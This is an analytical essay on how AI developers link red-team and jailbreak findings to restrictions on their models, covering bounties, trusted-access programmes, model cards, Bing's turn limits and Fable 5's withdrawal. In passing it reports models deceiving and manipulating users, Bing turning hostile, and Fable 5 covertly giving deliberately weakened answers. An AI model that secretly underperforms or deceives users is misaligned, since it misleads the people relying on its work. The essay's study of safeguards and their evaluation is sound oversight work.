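Developers often report how long testers spent trying to break the safeguards, but this measures effort. It would measure safety only if testers were equally likely to succeed in every hour, and even then 1,000 hours would be weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate. If they find none in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days would work 330 hours in just over four days, so the bounty's result is compatible with safeguards that a team of ten would typically break within a working week. Anthropic promises roughly that much, so the result doesn't contradict its claim, but it is far from showing that the safeguards are unbreakable.

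Hours of real testing also differ greatly in how much they yield. The bounty's participants averaged about 100 attempts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick tries. A few hours by the UK institute's specialists yielded more than most of those attempts. Access also matters, because an hour with automated tools may achieve as much as many hours of typing prompts by hand.

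By mid-June, Anthropic was citing "thousands of hours" of red teaming by the US government, the UK institute and other organisations (Quartz, 2026). The system card's account of its safeguard tests lists only about 1,000 hours for the public bounty, 20 for 10a Labs, and a few days each for some of the others. The US government may have supplied the rest, but the account doesn't include how long it spent or what it attacked.

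GPU-hours have the same weakness, and they also don't measure how efficient the search was. OpenAI counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attackers, and notes that its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing budget. A more efficient search could therefore find more jailbreaks in fewer GPU-hours. Comparing the rate of new jailbreaks at the end of the search with the rate at the start would be more useful. If the rate had fallen almost to zero, this kind of search could probably find few more.

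The time an expert team needs to succeed is a better measure, since it describes a result. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, reported that his team had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. In May 2026 the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). However, the institute had to adapt its work to long agentic tasks for Fable 5, and it warned against using the time it needed for that model in comparisons with others.

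Davies also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted jailbreaks. OpenAI's results for its smaller models fit this finding. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the family, refused 87.5% of the requests in the fixed cyber set, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%.

### The same model with and without the restriction

The clearest evidence that a restriction has any effect comes from a comparison in which OpenAI gave the same tasks to the same models under public access and under Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders.

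| Task completed | Sol, public | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, public | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised practice attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The model and the tasks stay the same, so the kind of access must account for nearly all of the difference. This comparison avoids the problem with OpenAI's early figure for GPT-4, which came from comparing two different models.

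OpenAI designed these tasks to check that Astra could still do useful defensive work, so the 2.4% also means that the public version fails at nearly all of this legitimate work. Daybreak Blue restores most of it, but only for users OpenAI approves. Vetted users complete 100% of the tasks that involve finding, analysing and patching flaws with either model.

A third condition is missing, in which skilled attackers try to get round the public version's safeguards. The restriction would be holding if they raised the completion rate from 2.4% to only 5%, but it would mainly be stopping honest people if they raised it to 80%. OpenAI's red teamers used ExploitBench to judge jailbreaks, so the company may have a similar measurement, but the card doesn't report one for the new jailbreaks.

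Attackers could also bypass the safeguards without a jailbreak, by stealing a vetted account or obtaining one by fraud. The 92% figure suggests how useful such an account would be. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considered and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue. It reports no test of how easily an impostor could get approved.

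### Who did the testing

OpenAI chose the four private organisations and doesn't name them. They had worked with the company on earlier launches, so they knew its safeguards well but also had a reason to stay on good terms with a customer. They had better access than an ordinary attacker, because they could see through a special testing connection which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. Their failure to find a serious jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards hold. But readers can't look for reports by unnamed organisations, and OpenAI gives no figure for how long the four spent testing. Its fuller internal safeguards report isn't public either.

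The card names SecureBio, which decided what requests Astra should refuse, but summarizes its results in OpenAI's words. Anthropic did better with the UK institute, letting it choose its own tests and printing the findings in the institute's words, including the warning that they were provisional. Readers can see from the institute's text that the launch post's short version left something out. That text is still a statement inside the developer's document, with far less detail than a full report would have.

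Testers who publish independently don't need the developer's permission, but they usually have only the access a customer has. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and concluded that sustained automated attacks can still reliably break even the best models.

Government testers can have much deeper access if the developer grants it. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given British government researchers access to early safeguards, unreleased versions of its models and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). According to Anthropic, government testers had recently turned a weak attack into an effective universal jailbreak, which the company was using to improve its defences.

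A year later, Anthropic didn't give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic gave no reason, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Mythos 5.1 is the version for vetted users, so these reports don't establish whether the institute tested the safeguards on the public Fable 5.1. But the institute depended on Anthropic for access to the next model, even though it had partly broken Fable 5's safeguards and made more progress against them than any other tester Anthropic named.

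## Google's model cards and framework reports, and Microsoft's transparency notes

OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of their safety information about a model in one long system card. Google and Microsoft spread it over several documents, so a reader may find a restriction in one document and the test behind it in another, but no explanation of the restriction in either.

Google writes a short model card for each model (nine pages for Gemini 3.1 Pro), covering topics from benchmark scores to hate speech. For some models it also publishes a longer report on the few severe dangers named in its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Below each one it sets an alert threshold to identify models that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

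### Three weeks without a card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that critics saw this as a breach of public commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google said that the release was experimental and that the documentation would follow.

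That defence is weak because the 2023 commitments called for a report on every significant new public release within their scope, and people outside Google were already using the model. The release's experimental status better justifies publishing provisional results than publishing none.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. In the introduction, it promised a detailed technical report once per model family, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on May 9, the introduction included only the first promise. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, worried that reporting "once per model family" would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

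Google has since partly addressed his criticism. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated in 2026, several of them for small or specialised models. Google also fully tested a variant of Gemini 2.5 because it differed so much from the standard version, and that variant was the first Gemini model to set off an alert about weapons.

### Fifteen experts and a precaution

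Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) links a red-team finding to a restriction more clearly than most of Google's documents do. Deep Think, a Gemini 2.5 variant released in August 2025, tests several hypotheses at once before it answers.

Eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through what a person with few resources would need at each stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They then estimated how much Deep Think's help would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save the attacker. They judged that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches at some stages. Google cites this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for concluding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. Google couldn't yet tell whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it added safeguards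 as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 that May.

Google says the experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but it doesn't publish their estimates. The disagreement matters because a model that doubles an attacker's chances would add 0.1 percentage points to a baseline of 0.1% but five points to a baseline of 5%. Google reasonably withheld the details of the attack scenarios to prevent misuse, but it could have published the range of the estimates without describing the scenarios.

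According to the card, the finding matters because the critical level concerns a model that significantly helps a poorly resourced person, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Google adds that real attacks are hard and prone to failure because they need restricted materials and specialised skills.

It also gives a partial reason for its choice of safeguards. The model and the systems around it block answers that would materially help an attack. Rate limits cap how much anyone can ask, which slows down people who try to extract information piece by piece. Automated monitoring flags suspicious use for human reviewers, who can have an account disabled. The monitoring runs after the fact, so it can't stop a dangerous answer. Google argues that building a weapon takes a long time and many conversations, which gives the monitoring many chances to detect it. This is plausible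 for someone who needs help at every stage, but weaker for someone who is stuck on one step or spreads the questions over several accounts.

The card doesn't show that the finding led to the rate limits. Google mentions the limits only in passing and gives no numbers, and Deep Think was slow and used a lot of compute, so it might have needed limits anyway.

Google publishes very little about what the safeguards changed. Red teams tested them, including against universal jailbreaks, but the card gives no success rate. Deep Think scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while staying safe, which may reflect a drawback of the safeguards, since Google counts refusals of harmless requests as losses. But the test covers all kinds of requests, so it doesn't show how often the weapons safeguards block a biologist's harmless requests.

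On the remaining risk, Google cites an internal safety case for its statement that the safeguards "address the risks we have identified". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before the launch, but the card gives only its conclusion. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on eight such documents from four companies, describes an industry-wide pattern in which the documents make companies publicly accountable for their models even when the evidence that mattered most to the decision stays private.

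### A restriction that outlived its finding

Three months later, Google reversed the finding but kept the restriction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that further analysis confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level for weapons. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, didn't reach even the alert threshold.

Google had changed the threshold in the meantime. The old definition concerned a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Under the new one, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if its help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which also depends on how likely people are to attempt an attack and succeed. Google considers the new definition better calibrated to the real world, but the change makes it hard to tell whether Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold because it was less helpful to an attacker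 or because Google had moved the threshold.

Some of the evidence suggests that the model itself made a difference. Experts again tried to get dangerous help from it, and this time they found minimal uplift over the web in all four fields. The main benefit was time saved by summarising public information. Gemini 3 Pro showed no statistically significant improvement over Deep Think on a test of virology troubleshooting, but it did improve on another set of biology tests, especially at planning gene cloning. The red-team results therefore changed along with the definition, and Google doesn't report how the new model would have been classified under the old one.

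Google kept the weapons safeguards as a precaution, so the 2025 red-team finding explains only why the restriction began. Keeping them may well be sensible, since removing a working safeguard brings little benefit if most users never encounter it.

A programmer can learn more about what the product will do from the report's paragraph on which answers Google prohibits than from most of the test results. An answer breaks the rules if it "helps with attacks in a concrete way". Answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook are allowed. In cybersecurity, for example, the model will analyse a published exploit, discuss defensive coding, or answer general questions about attack techniques as long as they don't target anyone in particular and the information is easy to find online.

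The line also fits the red team's finding, although Google doesn't make the connection. If the model mainly helps attackers by gathering public facts faster, a rule that permits textbook answers leaves much of that help in place, but Google judged the time saved too small to cause severe harm. The same rule would have been too permissive if the experts had found that speed was the main obstacle for attackers.

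Google also gave reasons for not restricting users in response to other findings in the report, which few developers do. In a study with 610 participants, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than a set of flashcards did on most measures, and an automated test found that it used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google found no evidence that it was more effective than its predecessor, and promised to keep monitoring. Outside testers also found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances. Google thought this might affect users in rare situations but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at acting covertly.

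### What an alert leads to

In the first version of its framework in 2024, Google DeepMind promised to draw up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, but didn't commit to any particular restriction. The table shows what happened in practice.

| Model | Danger | Result | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons | Alert reached; critical level not ruled out | Additional safeguards |
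| Gemini 3 Pro | Weapons | Below alert | Safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyberattacks | Alert reached; below critical level | Safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons | Below alert | Safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyberattacks | Alert reached; below critical level | More testing; safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Weapons | Alert reached; below critical level | Updated safeguards |

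An alert reliably leads to more testing or more caution, but models without one get safeguards too, so readers can't infer what a model will refuse just from knowing that it reached an alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This put it above Google's alert threshold. To test whether it had also reached the critical level, Google used 13 new challenges that simulate a complete attack, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. A challenge counts as solved if any of many attempts succeeds, so the zero isn't just bad luck on a single try. But 13 challenges are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model could solve up to about a fifth of similar ones. Google called these results preliminary.

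Google assessed that its cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but it gives no refusal rate, no jailbreak rate and no comparison of the model with and without those safeguards. This is the largest gap in the report. OpenAI's comparison of Astra under public and vetted access has limitations, but it does show that the restriction changes what people can do.

### Ten references to another card

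Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card in ten of its entries. These include the four most likely to explain a restriction: known limitations, acceptable use, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. For more on severe dangers, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro framework report.

The new information is mainly five automated scores, which Google says are "not human evaluation or red teaming". They show only the change from the previous model. The reported change in unsafe answers to text prompts, for example, is +0.10%. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether unsafe answers became slightly more common or twice as common.

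Google writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms its predecessor on both safety and tone. But in a later card it marks the same safety tests "lower is better", and by that reading two of the three safety scores got slightly worse. The changes are tiny, and Google's reviewers found that nearly all the apparent losses were either false alarms or not egregious. "About the same" would have been a more accurate summary, and Google says nearly that two sentences after claiming the improvement.

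The model card covers human red teaming in one short paragraph. Specialists outside the development team tested the model and passed on their main findings. The model met the launch thresholds for child safety and performed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro on content policies generally. Google doesn't say what the testers found, how many of them there were, or what the thresholds are. The card doesn't link any red-team finding to a limit on users.

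Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information about weapons, while Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode can give "highly accurate and actionable" information but still leaves out critical details. This suggests that the newer model is closer to the alert threshold, but outsiders can't tell how close because Google publishes neither a score nor the threshold.

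In August 2026, by contrast, red teaming led to the main safety finding in the card for a much cheaper model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that experts found the model gave modest help with weapons compared with the web. Some of the experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of an attack in both scenarios they tested. Because of this, Google declared that the model had reached the alert threshold.

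Google still placed the model below the critical level because its average red-team score was modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. The second reason is stronger, because the threshold concerns people who lack the expertise to steer the model. The average is less reassuring because it would be low even if three of ten testers got everything they needed and the other seven got nothing, and an attacker would only have to learn what those three did.

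In the card, Google also announces "updated safeguards to prevent misuse" in weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't say there that the red-team finding prompted the update, or describe what changed. The model's score on the test for unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is slightly worse. Stricter safeguards or ordinary variation between tests could explain the rise. Google links to a separate framework report for the details and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its safety policies.

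Google had also revised the framework again in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, this was the only update Google made without a press release. The revision added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, so the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Deep Think were reported under different sets of definitions.

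### Gemini 4 Argon goes to defenders first

Google's most visible restriction so far came on September 30, 2026, when it announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Vetted cyber defenders got the model first, through a trusted access programme called Fairwind. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that they received it without the cyber safeguards, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait.

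Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* argues that defenders need a head start on attackers, the same reason Anthropic gave for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April. Google prioritizes defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies.

Google also cited a critical vulnerability that Argon had found in software used by hospitals around the world, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). That finding supports giving defenders the model first, although one flaw is poor evidence of how often the model could find others.

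Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is much longer than the company's reports on earlier models. It brings together subjects that Google used to treat separately or leave out: the Fairwind programme, assessments of dangerous capabilities, the work of independent testers, and safeguards against misuse. About eight pages are about whether those safeguards hold, with sections on how Google rates the severity of a jailbreak and on resistance to attacks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The Gemini 3 Pro report covered all of that in a few sentences.

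The new format puts findings and restrictions in the same document, but still in different chapters. Google describes trusted access near the beginning, with the other safeguards, and assesses cyber capabilities about twenty pages later. Readers have to compare the two to check whether the restriction fits the evidence. This would be quicker if the entry on Fairwind named the test result that made vetting necessary and said what result would justify ending it.

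### Microsoft and the layer it adds

Microsoft faces a different problem because many of its AI products run on other companies' models. When Copilot, its assistant, refuses a request, the refusal might come from OpenAI's training, a filter Microsoft added, or Microsoft's instructions to the model. Even if Microsoft fully explains its own filters and instructions, the user may not learn why the request was refused.

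Microsoft's main documents for customers are its transparency notes, which explain how a service works, what it can and can't do, and which customer choices affect its performance. They are closer to the original idea of a model card than to a system card. A business that builds a product on a Microsoft service needs to know the service's weaknesses, but may be less interested in how the red team found them.

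Microsoft added filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Each filter sorted text by severity and by default blocked anything rated medium or higher. Customers could adjust the level, but had to apply to Microsoft to switch a filter off. The setting is easy to understand and any customer can test it. Justifying the "medium" default with red-team results would require comparing it with the other settings, for instance by counting how many harmful and harmless texts each one blocks.

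Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They argue that testers should attack whole products and not only models, because many weaknesses lie in the software around the model. In one case, the team found that an outdated component in a video-processing application exposed it to a well-known type of attack. The right response was to update the component, which required no restriction on users, so a document that listed only restrictions would have omitted the finding.

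The paper draws lessons from many products, most of them unnamed, so a customer can't use it to trace a limit in Copilot back to a test. It also warns against treating red teaming as a benchmark. Red teamers look for new kinds of harm, while benchmarks measure known ones, and a count of successful attacks means little if the testers chose their targets as they went. This is a fair objection to asking for an attack success rate in every case, but a developer can still describe the attack that led to a rule and repeat that attack once the rule is in place.

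Microsoft came closer to this with Phi-3, a family of small models that anyone can download. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider et al., 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle in which the red team attacked the model, the developers added training examples to address the weaknesses, and the red team attacked the new version, with the cycle repeated several times. The method suits a downloadable model because users can remove any filter that runs outside it, and Microsoft can't watch for misuse or close an account. The refusals have to be in the model itself, and a determined user can train even those away. Since 2025, Microsoft has also developed its own models under the name MAI. It can't point to a supplier's card for those, so any explanation of how the models themselves behave has to come from Microsoft.

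### Five turns with Bing

Microsoft's customers prompted its best-known restriction. In February 2023, the company opened a preview of a new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's paper on its approach to responsible AI, says the company began testing the model with OpenAI in late summer 2022, at first without safeguards, and then put the finished application through several rounds of red teaming.

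Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or declared its love. Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into answers that didn't match its intended tone. It admitted it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chat for entertainment. On February 17 it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and its answer.

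Microsoft linked the limit directly to a clear finding that very long sessions could confuse the model, which shorter sessions would prevent. It was vaguer about why the problem mattered. The word "tone" understates what happened when Bing told a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft didn't discuss how such a conversation might affect a lonelier or more fragile person.

Microsoft only partly explained why it chose five turns. If the trouble began at around 15 questions, a limit of ten would also have stayed below that point. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show that the limit would inconvenience few people, but not that it had to be so strict. A wide margin did make sense while Microsoft was working out what had gone wrong.

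Microsoft published no count of bad conversations before and after the change. It raised the limit to six turns within a week and, in steps, to 30 by June. Thirty turns is twice the length at which the original problems had appeared, so either other fixes had made long conversations safer or Microsoft had become willing to accept more risk. Complaint rates at each step would have shown which. Outsiders could confirm that the limit existed because the chat stopped, but only Microsoft had the records needed to tell whether it worked.

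The sequence also illustrates the limits of testing before launch. Both companies had red-teamed the system for months, but testers who look for dangerous instructions tend to end a conversation once they have succeeded or failed, while a curious user may continue for two hours.

### Restrictions with no red team behind them

Microsoft bases some of its strictest limits on grounds other than red-team findings. In June 2022 it stopped offering new customers face-recognition features that claimed to infer emotions or guessed attributes such as gender and age. It gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Other uses of the face-recognition service, including identifying people, required an application and an approved purpose.

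Microsoft's reasons were that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that facial expressions don't reveal them reliably across different groups of people, and that the guesses could lead to discrimination. No attack on the system could establish the first reason, and a higher test score wouldn't justify a product that claims to measure something that may not be measurable from a face. Like OpenAI with GPT-4V, Microsoft also considered blind users, and it kept the abilities available for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to people with impaired sight.

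Microsoft's rules for synthetic voices have a similar basis. A customer who wanted to copy someone's voice had to apply for access and supply a recording in which the speaker consented. Microsoft could compare that recording with the voice in the training data. The danger of impersonation is obvious enough that the restriction needs little testing to justify it. Testers could submit forged or spliced recordings to see whether the consent check works.

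These cases show that a missing red-team result is not always a fault. Readers should expect the developer to say which kind of reason it has for a restriction. Microsoft did so for emotions, and its explanation is easier to assess than a general reference to extensive testing.

Microsoft has also published a company-wide *Responsible AI Transparency Report* every year since 2024. The report can show who reviews products and how the company organises its testing. Because it covers hundreds of products, it is a poor source for the reason behind a particular setting in one of them.

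### The case for short documents

There are good reasons to keep these documents short. Few customers will read the whole report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google also updates its models every few weeks, and if Gemini 3.1 Pro behaves almost exactly like Gemini 3 Pro, repeating the same policies in full would hide the few changes. A single copy of the rules is easier to correct than a dozen that slowly diverge. Security is another reason to leave some details out.

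These arguments support leaving out repetition, but not the reason for a restriction, which usually takes little space. In the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, Google reports the red team's finding in one table cell and announces updated safeguards a few lines below. It could have added one sentence saying whether the finding led to the update, and another giving the share of the experts' successful prompts that the new safeguards block.

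Google's references to older cards often lead to a whole document, and sometimes from there to another, instead of directly to the passage that applies. Readers also have to assume that nothing relevant has changed since, which becomes riskier with each new model. A dated list of restrictions, with the finding behind each one and the model in which Google last tested it, would fit on a page and help both customers in a hurry and researchers who want to check.

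## What changed after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and changed one of its restrictions within a day. It withdrew the model on June 12 and brought it back on July 1 with a stricter classifier. It then loosened its rules on biology in August and on cybersecurity in September. Readers can use these changes to check whether Anthropic gave its full reasons in June, since full reasons should explain why each rule later changed.

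### A limit users couldn't see

In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Fable 5 handed a request about cybersecurity or biology to Claude Opus 4.8. Under the limit on help with building frontier AI models, Fable 5 instead gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card.

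Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, many because the limit was secret. Anthropic then decided to make it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

Anthropic's stated reason, that it didn't want to speed up less careful developers, supports the limit but not keeping it secret. Secrecy might have made the limit harder to evade, because a rival wouldn't know when it had triggered the classifier. But honest users could have relied on weakened answers, and outside testers could have mistaken them for the model's best work. The original account contained no assessment of these risks.

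### Nearly three weeks offline

Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal, and Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

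Accounts of the next day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and didn't explain the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull its latest model. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and the government then acted reluctantly.

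Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic needed approval before it could give either model to any foreign national, including its own employees and people living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the order gave no specifics about the danger. The company had seen the jailbreak technique find only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and other public models could find them too. It argued that if everyone had to recall models over such narrow jailbreaks, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

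Anthropic and the government seem to have been judging different risks. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while an administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, a bypass is alarming because of what the model can do without its safeguards, even if the first results are ordinary. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that this technique gave attackers little, but it can't rule out that a variation would have given them more. The better evidence on that point is that no outside tester had found a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

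The jailbreak doesn't fully explain the order either, because an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cyber abilities that Fable 5's safeguards withheld. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier loss of trust, citing *The Washington Post*. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

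Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak. But it didn't explain in the launch post how serious a jailbreak would have to be before it withdrew the model, and the government hadn't published a standard for this either. When someone found a jailbreak, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether it was serious enough to withdraw the model.

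### A stricter classifier and its price

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. None of the listed terms is a measurable standard, so outsiders can't predict what finding would lead to another withdrawal.

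Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added a detail missing from the June 12 statement. In one case, Fable 5 had gone beyond finding minor flaws and had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the older and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so readers can't judge whether the fix was worth it.

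By Anthropic's own account, the benefit was probably small. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request, an attacker would have got a similar answer from it. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and attackers can change their wording.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, predicted this problem. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes her as writing that any attempted fix "would only weaken the model for defense". Defenders have to find flaws to repair them, so a classifier that blocks one task tends to block the other. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models weren't uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. The letter is evidence of how defenders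 saw the trade-off, but its argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at these tasks than any other model.

Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the withdrawal changed the product modestly. The larger changes were in what Anthropic promised the government, including earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and in what it told the public about its rules.

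### Four kinds of cyber request

At launch, programmers knew that Fable 5 would block some harmless cybersecurity requests, but not which ones. In July, Anthropic published a list that sorts requests into four categories, alongside its draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
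| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised practice attacks), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

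Anthropic categorizes uses by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them, and prohibits those that help attackers far more. Many security professionals do high-risk tasks every day, but a classifier can't determine from the request alone whether someone has permission to attack a system.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, leaving what it calls a "safety margin". Classifiers can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, and the margin lets them catch dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

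Anthropic also considers a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier but obtains only something from the margin. It classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor for this reason. That is reasonable for finding flaws that many other models can also find. The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report is harder to classify, because writing exploits belongs to the high-risk category. Anthropic's best argument for calling it minor is that much weaker models could do the same.

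The rule on finding flaws is hard to apply. The classifier has to act before or during the search, but it may become clear only after Fable 5 has found a flaw whether other models would find it hard to detect. The correct category also changes whenever a rival releases a better model. These problems make a wide margin easier to understand, and may help explain why Anthropic soon replaced the rule.

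### Biology: 85% fewer fallbacks

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, nearly all biology questions went to Opus 4.8. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed this restriction on August 7. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to Opus 4.8 fell by about 85%.

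Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or help with biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic admitted that the model therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

In June, Anthropic said that a precise classifier would take longer to build. It had a more precise one two months later, which supports that explanation. The August post estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

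There is much less evidence on safety. Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be put to harmful use, but it gave no miss rate, and "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%. On June 30, it had published a figure for the attack it blocked but none for the harmless requests affected. In August, it published a figure only for the harmless requests.

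Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. This makes false positives less harmful because the user gets a better answer. But a dangerous request also gets help from a more capable model, so safety depends partly on Opus 5's own safeguards.

### Why a fallback rate isn't enough

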